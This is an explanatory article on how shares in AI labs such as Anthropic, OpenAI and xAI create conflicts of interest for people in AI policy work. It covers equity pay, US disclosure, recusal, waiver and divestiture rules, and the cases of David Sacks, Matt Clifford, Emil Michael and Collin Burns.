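# Conflicts of interest from AI company shares in AI policy work

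## How shares in an AI lab create a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest arises when someone has a duty to judge a matter on its merits and also has a private stake in the outcome. In AI policy, the person with the duty may be a civil servant drafting safety rules, a think-tank researcher advising on them, or a foundation officer choosing which research to fund. The private stake is often shares in an AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. Labs recruit from the same small pool of specialists as governments and research institutes, and they pay in large part with shares. People who move from a lab to policy work bring their shares with them, and people in policy work who marry lab employees gain a stake through their spouses.

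### A risk to judgement

A person can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong, because the term describes a risk. An analyst who owns shares in a lab has one from the day she starts work on a rule that would affect the lab, even if her advice turns out to be excellent. A finding of misconduct needs separate evidence, for instance that she slanted a conclusion, leaked a draft or traded on what she knew.

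Defining the conflict by circumstances is practical because other people cannot inspect someone's motives, and often that person cannot either. An argument against a rule may be sound and also serve the interests of the person making it. Bias can also work against the lab, as when a former employee anxious to prove her independence criticises it more harshly than the evidence warrants.

A conflict is actual when an analyst owns shares whose price could be moved by a rule she is working on. It is only apparent when a reasonable outsider would suspect such a stake but none exists. Suppose she has sold all her shares, but a journalist finds an old biography that lists her as a shareholder. She gains nothing from a lenient rule, yet readers may discount her work until she corrects the record. Apparent conflicts matter because policy advice is of little use if the people who must act on it do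 not trust it.

Companies apply the same reasoning to their own oversight. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, says that a trust elects most of the company's board and describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". A trustee with a large shareholding would have a personal reason to prefer profit when it conflicted with the company's stated public purpose.

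### How labs pay their staff in equity

Equity means ownership in a company, held as shares or as rights to receive or buy shares. A lab can grant an employee shares directly, but more often it grants restricted stock units or options. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver one share once certain conditions are met. An option gives the employee the right to buy shares at a fixed "exercise price", however high the market price rises.

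When Anthropic listed, options covered about 1.77 billion of its shares and restricted stock units covered another 1.03 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At the offer price of $83, these were worth $232.5 billion before tax and the cost of exercising the options, an average of about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. The prospectus gives only totals, so this average does not show what any one person holds.

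When a share price falls, the gain from exercising an option can shrink by a larger proportion than the share price does. The average exercise price at Anthropic was $2.91, so with the shares at $111.50, an employee could gain $108.59 by exercising a typical option. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce that gain by $11.15, or about 10%. A newer option with an exercise price of $100 would yield a gain of only $11.50, and the same fall would wipe out nearly all of it. The same rule can therefore put very different proportions of two people's gains at risk, even if they hold the same number of options.

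Promised shares vest when they become the employee's own. Gerut (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that the restricted stock units awarded to Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, vest in quarterly instalments over several years after the company's listing, as long as they still work there. An employee who resigns normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest.

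Before an AI lab lists on a stock exchange, its staff can't sell their shares on a public market. Some labs organise tender offers, in which investors buy shares from employees at a set price. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was preparing one. It closed in April, with employees offering fewer shares than investors wanted, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026). So a former employee who still owns shares may have had a chance to sell them and chosen not to.

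After a listing comes the lock-up, a period in which insiders may not sell some or all of their shares. Anthropic's ends in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the schedule from the prospectus:

- On the first day of trading, current and former employees and consultants, together with officers and directors other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares.
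- Blocks of 303 million to 353 million shares come free on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February.
- About 1.7 billion more follow once the company has reported its results for 2026, and the rest in steps over the following year.

A former employee who has since joined a ministry may thus own shares that she would gladly sell and cannot.

### The listing of Anthropic, and the position at OpenAI and xAI

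Anthropic (2026) announced a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including those the underwriters had an option to buy. The company sold about 1.103 billion, and existing shareholders sold the other 24 million or so. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported an opening price of $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. In February, the planned tender offer had assumed a valuation of at least $350 billion. A holding that an ethics officer might have considered modest at the start of the year could have been its owner's largest asset by the end.

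Anthropic's share price has fluctuated since its IPO. It closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026) and at $88.30 on the second. In the following week it fell as low as $73.85, below the offer price, and then recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). By 3 December it was $121.04.

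OpenAI shares are a financial interest even though the company is not publicly listed. They are harder to sell than listed shares, and harder to value because they have no daily price. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) now puts the listing in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, the company is seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion.

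xAI no longer has shares of its own. It merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, and a stake in the lab now takes the form of SpaceX stock, which listed in June at $135 a share. This cuts two ways. An AI rule that would have hurt xAI badly will move SpaceX's price by less, since rockets and satellites account for much of its value. On the other hand, an official who works on launch licences may now have a conflict because of shares that a spouse earned by training language models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes talks on a further merger with Tesla, which would extend the problem to people who regulate cars. Many of these shares will also stay locked up for some time: The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* gives mid-2027 as the end of SpaceX's staggered schedule.

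### An analyst with 2,000 shares

Suppose an analyst leaves Anthropic for a government AI office and keeps 2,000 vested shares, worth $223,000 at the opening price of $111.50. Her office is considering a safety rule that she expects to cut Anthropic's share price by 10%. If the office adopts the rule, she expects to lose $22,300.

How strong an incentive is that? It depends partly on her influence. If her memo can shift the chance of the rule's adoption by only five percentage points, the expected cost of recommending it is:

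2,000 shares × $111.50 × 10% × 5% = $1,115

The last factor is 100% for an official who alone decides whether to sign, so the whole $22,300 is at stake. The sum for a junior analyst looks small, but she will write many memos over a year. Even a small sum can bias her without her noticing, because few people do this multiplication and the shares simply make the arguments against the rule seem better to them.

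Her incentive remains even when the market changes the value of her holding by far more than the rule would, because she expects to be about a tenth poorer with the rule than without it, whatever else happens to the price. Between the low in late November and the close on 3 December, her holding rose from $147,700 to $242,080 for reasons that had nothing to do with her office. Swings like that make it hard to detect the effect of a rule afterwards.

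An observer also cannot tell from the holding alone which way she will lean. A costly licensing scheme might hurt Anthropic's smaller rivals more than Anthropic, and so raise Anthropic's share price. In that case, the same 2,000 shares give her a reason to favour the stricter rule.

If the shares belong to her husband and the couple pool their money, the household still loses $22,300. Keeping separate accounts weakens the incentive but doesn't end it, since she presumably still wants him to prosper. If he also works at the lab, his salary and future share awards add to the incentive. US ethics law counts a spouse's shares as the official's own. A brother's shares are a less clear case. She gains no money from them, but she may care about his losses, and outsiders may suspect that she does.

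**Unvested shares.** Suppose she is on leave from Anthropic and the 2,000 shares have not vested. She might discount the loss from the rule because she may never receive them. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of getting them, the rule costs her an expected $13,380. But vesting depends on her going back, so a falling-out with the company could cost her the full $223,000, ten times the undiscounted loss from the rule. This gives her a second and larger incentive, which is to keep her employer happy even on questions that will never affect the share price.

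**A promise to charity.** Suppose next that she has publicly promised to give away 80% of the shares but has signed nothing. If she keeps her promise, she bears $4,460 of the loss and the charity bears $17,840. But she can still change her mind, and she owns all the shares until she hands them over. Even if she is certain to keep her word, the rule would leave less money for a cause she presumably cares about. The promise makes greed a less likely motive, but she still has a stake in the share price. Gerut notes that the pledges by Anthropic's founders are also non-binding.

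**An index fund.** Suppose she has no lab shares but keeps $223,000 in a broad index fund, 1% of which is in Anthropic. A 10% fall in Anthropic costs her $223, which is unlikely to sway anyone. Millions of savers are in the same position, many without having chosen it. Funds that follow certain indexes had to buy SpaceX shares within ten trading days of its listing, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026).

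A narrower fund can bring back the conflict of interest. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reported that Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index heavy in technology companies, on 21 December. A strict AI rule might also hurt the chipmakers and cloud companies in such a fund. If those companies made up 40% of her money and fell by 2%, she would lose a further $1,784.

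The fund is an indirect interest, one that a person holds through something else she owns or belongs to. Shares in her own name are a direct interest. Indirect interests are easy to overlook because a list of someone's investments may not mention the lab. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among seven companies that bought about $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. Anyone who owns shares in any of those three also has a stake in Anthropic, though usually a small one.

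### Ties that involve no shares

A person with no investments can still have a lot of money at stake, probably most often because they hope to work at a lab. Suppose such a researcher would like to join Anthropic in two years. If the offer included equity worth just 1% of the current average per employee, that would be about $439,000, or nearly twice the analyst's whole holding. A form that covers only investments would not reveal this interest.

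Loyalty is harder to value in money than shares are. The analyst spent years with her former colleagues, trusts their account of what is technically feasible, and would find it unpleasant to write that they had been careless. A grudge would also distort her judgement, in the other direction. A researcher whose salary depends on a grant from a lab, or from a donor who made a fortune in lab shares, may worry that her grant won't be renewed if she publishes a critical paper, even if the funder never says so.

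### The remedies

Organisations and governments use five remedies for such conflicts, alone or together. Disclosure means reporting the financial interest to an employer, an ethics office or the public, so that others can take it into account. Recusal means taking no part in a decision that could affect the interest. A waiver is written permission for an official to work on a matter despite a financial interest in it. Divestment means selling, giving away or forfeiting the interest. Refusing money means turning down a grant, a fee or an award of shares, so that no financial tie forms.

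## How officials report interests, step aside and obtain waivers

In the United States, federal law requires officials to report their financial interests. They must also stay out of decisions that affect those interests, unless a superior grants a waiver. The Office of Government Ethics writes the detailed rules and advises on hard cases. Each department applies the rules to its own staff, and the White House applies them to the president's advisers. This means the office hiring someone also decides whether her investments are a problem.

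### Disclosure forms

Senior officials file a public report, Form 278e, when they start, once a year after that, and when they leave. They list their assets, debts, outside positions and any arrangement with a former employer, such as unvested shares, as well as what their spouses and dependent children own. New officials have 30 days to file but can get more time. For example, Warrington became counsel to the president on 20 January 2025 and signed his form on 3 April, after getting a 45-day extension (Warrington, 2025, *Public Financial Disclosure Report*).

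Filers give the value of each asset as a range. The analyst's 2,000 Anthropic shares would fall in the $100,001 to $250,000 range both at their November low of $147,700 and on 3 December, when they were worth $242,080. If the shares belonged only to her husband, she could report any amount above $1 million as "over $1,000,000". The average Anthropic employee's equity is worth many times that, so the form can conceal most of the value of the shares when an official's spouse works there.

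Less senior staff whose work involves contracts, grants or regulation file Form 450, a confidential report that only ethics officials see. They list their assets but not what each is worth. Most special government employees, who serve at most 130 days a year, also file this form.

Neither form covers whether someone hopes to work at a lab, is friends with its staff or has a brother who owns shares in it. Someone with a broad index fund names only the fund, not the companies it holds. Even the public reports take some effort to find. On the White House's *Public Disclosures* page, a reader has to request each official's report separately and wait for an email.

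### The criminal conflict statute

Disclosure alone does not allow an official to work on a matter that affects her shares. The main prohibition, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars her from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful offence. Prosecutors do not have to show that she made money or gave bad advice.

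Under Office of Government Ethics regulations, an official's participation is personal if she does the work herself or directs a subordinate who does it. It is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even when someone else makes the final decision. The analyst's memo on a safety rule would normally count, but booking a room for the meeting would not.

A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them. Examples include a contract with Anthropic and a rule for a single industry, such as the regulators' standard example of a safety standard for trucks on interstate highways. A change to how all businesses calculate depreciation is too broad to qualify. By the same reasoning, a safety rule for AI labs would be a particular matter, but a national AI strategy that also dealt with schools, hospitals and the power grid might not be.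 The statute may therefore not cover the most influential document an AI adviser works on, even though it covers a narrow technical standard.

The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the interest, which means a close causal link between the decision and the effect, and a real possibility that the effect will occur. An effect that comes only through the general economy does not count. The amount of money is irrelevant, so the analyst's $22,300 loss and a loss of $20 would both meet the test.

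An official must treat some other people's interests as her own. In the standard promise that nominees sign before taking office, as the Office of Government Ethics publishes it, these include the interests of:

- a spouse or minor child;
- a general partner in a business partnership;
- an organisation in which the official is an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, even if unpaid.

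The statute also attributes to an official the interests of any organisation with which she is negotiating for a job or has an arrangement about future employment. This would cover an official on leave from Anthropic with a right to return, even if she owned no shares in the company. A researcher who only hopes to join Anthropic in two years has no disqualifying interest yet, but the rules begin to restrict her when she starts looking for work there, for instance by sending an application.

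Stepping aside is enough to comply. The official tells her supervisor that she can't work on the matter, and somebody else does it.

### Exemptions for small holdings

Congress allowed the Office of Government Ethics to exempt interests too small or remote to matter. The limits in the Office of Government Ethics' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* depend on the kind of matter:

- If a company is a party to the matter, as in a contract or an investigation, the official may own up to $15,000 of its shares. If several companies are parties, the limit applies to all of them together.
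- If the matter affects a whole class of companies, she may own up to $25,000 in any one of them and $50,000 in all of them together.
- She may own any amount of a diversified mutual fund, but no more than $50,000 in funds that concentrate on the affected sector.

An official must add her spouse's and minor children's holdings to her own. The agency raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000 in a 2002 Federal Register notice. It has not changed since, although prices have risen by more than 70%.

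At Anthropic's opening price of $111.50, 134 shares were worth $14,941 and came within the exemption. One more share brought the total to $15,052.50, over the limit. By 3 December, when the price was $121.04, an official could own at most 123 shares and remain exempt. An official who owned 134 shares and properly started work on an Anthropic contract in November would have had to stop, even though she had bought no more shares.

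The exemptions for shares cover only publicly traded ones. Holdings in Anthropic could not qualify before it listed on 19 November, and holdings in OpenAI still don't. An official with one OpenAI share therefore needs a waiver to work on an OpenAI contract, while a colleague with $14,000 of Google shares can work on a Google contract without one. The distinction makes some sense because an ethics officer can't easily check an unlisted holding against a dollar limit.

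### Former employers

An official who sold all her shares before joining the government may still favour her old colleagues. The Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) sets out an impartiality rule that covers anyone she has worked for in the past year. If her former employer is a party to a matter, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, she should stay out of it unless her agency authorises her to take part. Breaking this rule can lead to discipline but is not in itself a crime.

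Under the Office of Government Ethics' definitions, the rule also covers a company that employs the official's spouse, parent or child. The definitions do not include siblings' employers. An official whose brother owns Anthropic shares would have to rely on a general provision that lets her raise any other circumstance that might cast doubt on her impartiality.

The period is two years if her former employer gave her a "covered payment", as the Office of Government Ethics calls it. A covered payment is cash or investments worth more than $10,000 that the employer decided to give her after learning of her government job, outside its normal pay arrangements. A lab could trigger this longer period by letting a departing employee's shares vest early as a favour.

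The impartiality rule applies only to matters with specific parties, and the table shows how much this limits it. None of the three officials in the table has a waiver or any other relevant interest. The share price is $111.50.

| Official | Contract with Anthropic | Safety rule for AI labs | Broad national AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 2,000 Anthropic shares | Must stay out | Must stay out | Can probably take part |
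| Owns 134 Anthropic shares | Can take part | Can take part | Can take part |
| Owns no shares, left Anthropic six months ago | Should normally stay out | Can take part | Can take part |

### The tests for a waiver

An official who can't use an exemption can ask for a waiver. She must describe the matter and the interest in full to the person responsible for her appointment, and get written permission before she does the work. That person has to conclude that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of her services.

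The regulations list factors to weigh in deciding whether to grant a waiver, including the value of the interest in dollars and as a share of the official's assets, how much discretion she has, how sensitive the matter is, and whether changing her duties would solve the problem. The person granting the waiver should consult the Office of Government Ethics where practicable, but the office cannot veto the waiver.

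Special government employees on federal advisory committees can get a waiver on easier terms. They qualify if the person who appoints them finds that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict, even if the interest is substantial.

### David Sacks

In December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Fortune (2024) reported that Sacks, who would be a special government employee, would not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, although the conflict rules would still apply. Because he stayed on as a general partner of his investment firm, Craft Ventures, section 208 required him to count the firm's interests as well as his own, so selling only his personal holdings would not have removed the conflict.

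According to Weiss (2025), he and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency investments, including Bitcoin and shares in the exchange Coinbase. At least $85 million of this was his own. He also sold, or began to sell, stakes in AI-related companies such as Meta, Amazon and xAI.

The White House gave David Sacks two waivers, one for crypto and one for AI. The crypto waiver is dated 5 March 2025, but sources disagree about when the AI waiver was issued. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) dates both to March, while *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates the AI waiver to June. The White House probably issued the AI waiver in March and published it later, since Axios (2025) reported that the AI memo was posted online on 13 June. If so, Sacks worked under the waiver for more than two months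 before the public could read it.

According to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, the crypto waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", meaning matters that affect the industry as a whole. The White House reasoned that his remaining stakes in private crypto companies were not substantial enough to influence him because they made up less than 3.8% of his investments. The regulations allow a comparison with total wealth, but a small percentage of a very rich person's investments can be a large sum. Someone with $1 billion in investments could hold almost $38 million in such stakes and still be below 3.8%.

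The White House said that Sacks had sold or begun to sell over 99% of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict over AI. That figure depends on which companies are counted. The New York Times found that he had kept, directly or through Craft, 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. In the waiver, the White House classed 11 of them as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, including 41 with "AI" in their names. It argued that many of the software companies made no material use of AI in their core business, but expected many of them to do so in future. An official who shapes AI policy for years therefore also has an interest in companies that may adopt AI later.

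The published filings don't give the value of the stakes Sacks kept or the dates of his sales. A White House spokeswoman told The New York Times that Sacks had recused himself from each matter that could affect his interests until he sold the interest or received a waiver. Nobody outside the government can check this without the sale dates.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). In her view, they lacked objective analysis and amounted to a promise not to prosecute him. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2025), asked the Office of Government Ethics what advice it had given and whether it would seek Sacks's consent to publish his confidential disclosure form.

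Critics also pointed to particular policies. Sacks backed the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a constant price. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, a company that serves stablecoin issuers, and The New York Times estimated that the stake was worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. In May 2025, Sacks negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly from Nvidia, to the United Arab Emirates. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that none of his holdings benefited from the chip deal and that the GENIUS Act contained no specific benefit for BitGo. Sacks needed a waiver because section 208 also covers benefits that a company shares with the rest of its industry, so the lack of a specific benefit for BitGo does not rule out a conflict.

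Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflict among his firm's investments. He may well be right about the costs, but they are weak evidence about the incentive from the investments he kept. The crypto waiver, as quoted in Warren's letter, left the decision to the "sound discretion of the agency", here the White House. The same document records that the ethics office was consulted but does not give its opinion.

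His supporters argued that the country needed him. Fortune (2025) described him as a former chief operating officer of PayPal and a successful founder and investor, and few people with such experience own nothing relevant. This is a fair argument for hiring him, but it doesn't show why he had to keep so many of the stakes. Shares in private companies can, however, be hard to sell quickly.

He was a special government employee, a status that lets people keep private jobs because their government work is supposed to be temporary. In September 2025, eight members of Congress said in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2025) that he would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day. Craft said that he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House did not publish a count of the days he worked.

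Sacks left the adviser's post in March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a federal advisory committee. If he serves there as a special government employee, he could seek a waiver under the easier test. According to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile, 12 of the council's 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments.

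He remained influential without the title. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him in June as stepping back from day-to-day involvement, but CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still called him a top Trump adviser on AI in September. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new AI czar (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

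### When a job covers the whole industry

Recusal works well for an official who handles 50 contracts and owns shares in one of the contractors, because a colleague can take that contract. It works less well for an AI adviser with shares in a lab, because rules on model testing, chip exports and government purchasing may all affect the lab. Stepping aside from all of them would leave her little to do, but if she steps aside only when the lab is a party, she can still write the rules that it must follow.

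An official may also have to step aside from decisions about companies in which she holds no shares. An official with Anthropic shares, for example, would have to avoid work on a contract that went to OpenAI if Anthropic had bid for it. Handing the work to her deputy may not help, because she still takes part personally if she directs the deputy's work. In a small technical office, she may be the only person who understands the subject. She can also influence what the office works on without taking a formal decision, for example by giving a proposal low priority.

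Matt Clifford's case in Britain shows that recusal can fail even when an official's job is much broader than AI. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, from neurotechnology to climate research. He had also written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In early September 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, and planned to stay on as ARIA's chair.

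Anthropic said that Clifford would recuse himself from any ARIA matter involving the company, on terms agreed with the agency and a government department. Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, reported that ARIA's executives, rather than Clifford as chair, would decide on purchases and on spending within programmes. On paper, this was stricter than the treatment of Sacks, whose waivers let him work on matters that affected his investments. But the recusal covered only decisions inside ARIA, and Clifford would still have been paid to put Anthropic's case to governments, including the one that funded ARIA.

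Five days after he started at Anthropic, Clifford announced he would leave ARIA. He said he did not want his new job to distract from the agency's work, but the Guardian reported that senior members of Parliament had forced him out. Stan (2026) notes in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the facts fit either account. Members of Parliament have since asked to see the assessments on which the department based its approval.

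## Selling or giving up the shares

An AI adviser who owns shares in a lab may have to step aside from most of her work, but she can do all of it if she sells them. After selling, the analyst with 2,000 Anthropic shares would no longer lose $22,300 if her office adopted the safety rule, and she could write the memo without a waiver. She should sell before she starts work on the rule. If she sells when she knows a costly rule is coming and the public doesn't, she passes the loss on to the buyer and may be guilty of insider trading.

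Selling the shares doesn't change her other ties to the lab. She still has friends there, and if she spent years defending its approach to safety, a critical memo would be awkward for her to write. She may also hope to go back.

Senator Warren (2025) raised this last problem with Emil Michael before he became the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. She asked him to sell holdings that the department's decisions could affect, and to stay out of matters involving former clients and employers for four years. She also asked him to wait four years after leaving office before joining any company he had dealt with there. In his ethics agreement, published by the Office of Government Ethics, he promised to stay out of matters involving former employers for two years, as the law requires of Defense Department staff, and made no promise about later jobs.

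### Postponing the tax

Selling can be expensive because someone who joined a lab early may owe tax on nearly the whole sale price, in a year when she would not otherwise have sold. In 1989 Congress created the certificate of divestiture, which lets an official postpone that tax. The Office of Government Ethics' *Public Financial Disclosure, Conflicts of Interest, and Certificates of Divestiture* (1990) states that the certificate's purpose is to reduce the burden that such sales add to government service.

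26 U.S.C. 1043 (U.S. Code, 2015) lets executive branch employees, federal judges, and their spouses and minor or dependent children get a certificate for tax relief when they sell assets. Special government employees are not eligible, so David Sacks could not get this relief when he sold his investments.

The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure:

1. The official asks her agency's ethics office for a certificate. She describes the property, explains how she acquired it and agrees to sell it.
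2. The agency sends the request to the Office of Government Ethics with an opinion on why the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with a conflict rule.
3. If the director of that office issues the certificate, she sells.
4. Within 60 days of the sale, she reinvests the proceeds in US government bonds or diversified funds.

An official must get a certificate of divestiture before selling the shares. In one of the regulations' examples, a nominee sells her shares right after her confirmation hearing and asks for a certificate once she is in office, but she can't get one because she has already sold.

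Suppose an official's shares cost her $200,000 and she sells them for $1.2 million. Her gain is $1 million, and at a rate of 20% she would normally owe $200,000 and have $1 million left to invest. With a certificate, she can put the full $1.2 million into an index fund and pay nothing yet. For tax purposes, however, the fund now counts as having cost her much less than she paid for it:

$1,200,000 − $1,000,000 of untaxed gain = $200,000

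If she later sells the fund for $1.2 million, she has a taxable gain of $1 million and owes the $200,000 she postponed. Until then, she can keep that money invested. If the fund grows by 25% before she sells it, she ends up with $1.24 million after tax. If she had paid the tax at the start and invested the rest in the same fund, she would end up with $1.2 million after tax. She avoids the tax entirely only in special cases, such as when she dies still owning the fund, because her heirs can generally treat its value at her death as its cost.

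She postpones the whole tax only if she reinvests all the proceeds. If she puts $900,000 into the fund and spends the other $300,000, she owes tax on $300,000 straight away, which comes to $60,000.

The certificate may help lab employees less than other investors, because it covers only capital gains. In one example in the regulations, a Commerce Department employee can't get a certificate for shares he acquired by exercising options from an employee plan, because his gain counts as ordinary income. The tax authorities also generally treat restricted stock units as wages when the employee receives the shares, so the employee can postpone tax only on growth after that date.

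An official who wants a certificate must agree to sell everything that causes the conflict, although she may keep an exempt amount, such as $15,000 of a listed company's shares. If a price rise later takes her over the limit, the ethics office will not issue another certificate, so she would have to pay the tax on any further sale at the normal time. Someone who kept 134 Anthropic shares would have been over the limit by 3 December.

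### Unvested and locked-up shares

Officials can't sell unvested shares and usually forfeit them unless the company lets them vest early. Michael's ethics agreement covers his stakes in about 30 companies one by one. For most of his unvested holdings, he agreed to forfeit whatever the company had not let vest early by the time he took office. If a company did let them vest early, he would for two years stay out of any matter in which it was a party.

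Perplexity, an AI search company, had different terms. It could either buy back his unvested shares for no more than he had paid or let him keep them. A company that might seek Pentagon contracts could therefore decide how many of its shares a senior Pentagon official owned.

A lock-up can delay the sale of vested shares. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). If those terms applied to the analyst, she could have sold 200 shares for $22,300 at the opening price. Her remaining 1,800 shares would have been worth $200,700, far above the exemption for small holdings. She could sell those only in stages from 15 December, so she might be unable to keep a promise to sell everything within 90 days.

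Until she can sell, she has to recuse herself or get a waiver. Underwriters can usually release a shareholder from a lock-up early, but this would be a favour to someone about to regulate the company. Many lock-ups allow gifts if the recipient accepts the same restriction, so giving the shares to a charity may be the quickest way to dispose of them. If she has a certificate and sells in stages, she has 60 days after each sale to reinvest the proceeds of that sale.

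### Emil Michael

Michael is a former Uber executive whose Pentagon post is in effect that of chief technology officer, as Lazarus (2026), in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*, describes it. In April 2026 the Guardian reported that he had kept a stake in xAI while the Pentagon was making deals with the company. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* gives the main dates and figures from his filings:

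- **March 2025:** Michael disclosed a stake in xAI worth between $500,000 and $1 million, which he held through an entity called KQ Partners.
- **May 2025:** He took office.
- **14 July 2025:** xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same day, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).
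- **18 December 2025:** The Office of Government Ethics issued a certificate of divestiture for the xAI stake.
- **22 December 2025:** The War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced an agreement to add xAI's models to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff.
- **9 January 2026:** Michael sold the stake for between $5 million and $25 million.

Based on these ranges, Michael's stake may have risen by as little as $4 million or as much as $24.5 million after he disclosed it, so the reported gain of up to $24 million is close to the maximum. His total profit can't be calculated from these figures because the price he originally paid is not public. The buyer's identity is not public either. Michael later sold his Perplexity stake too.

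Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, said that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official keep AI stock while working on AI matters. "You would have a very high chance of violating the criminal statute," he said. Under section 208, however, owning the shares was not a crime unless Michael also knowingly worked on a matter that affected them.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations", but the department did not answer detailed questions. Michael oversaw the department's dealings with AI companies, so some involvement is plausible, but the public record doesn't show whether he chose xAI, approved either deal, recused himself or had a waiver.

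The certificate shows that the ethics office thought there was a conflict to resolve. The office can issue one only if a sale is reasonably necessary to comply with a conflict rule, or if a congressional committee has demanded the sale. The department signed its agreement with xAI four days later, while Michael still owned the stake.

Part of the delay may have been innocent, since he had to wait for the certificate if he wanted to postpone the tax, and private shares can take weeks to sell. This doesn't explain why the certificate came seven months after he took office. In his ethics agreement, he promised to sell, within 90 days of his confirmation, other holdings including Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and a fund run by Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures. The agreement doesn't name xAI or KQ Partners, so it set no specific deadline for that stake. He also knew how certificates worked, since the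 Office of Government Ethics lists four others that it issued to him in 2025, with much lower serial numbers than the last one.

His dealings with xAI's competitors raise the same question. Lazarus reported in February 2026 that Michael and other Pentagon officials had pressed Anthropic to make its Claude model available for "all lawful purposes" under a deal worth roughly $200 million. He had sold his xAI stake by then, but if he was already negotiating with Anthropic before 9 January, he was bargaining with a rival of a company he partly owned. He has kept his influence over the whole industry since the sale. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes him as a member of President Trump's "super intelligence" task force.

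### Collin Burns

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, seems to have done more to remove his conflict and fared worse. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked him to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models. Press reports said that he gave up Anthropic equity to take the job, and that the administration removed him after four days because of his ties to the company.

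The department's account is different. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still going through the hiring process. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, without mentioning Anthropic. The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic at the time, so the reported motive is plausible.

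No public document confirms that Burns gave up equity. The ethics office's list of certificates had no entry for him in September 2026, but this is weak evidence either way. He would not have needed a certificate to forfeit unvested shares, since forfeiting them would have produced no taxable gain, and he may have left before he could get one for any vested shares. The reports may be right, but they do not establish how much he gave up or whether he kept anything.

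If they are right, his case shows that divestment can't satisfy a superior who distrusts anyone who used to work at a lab, even though it can answer the charge that an official will profit from helping that lab.

### Giving up shares by choice

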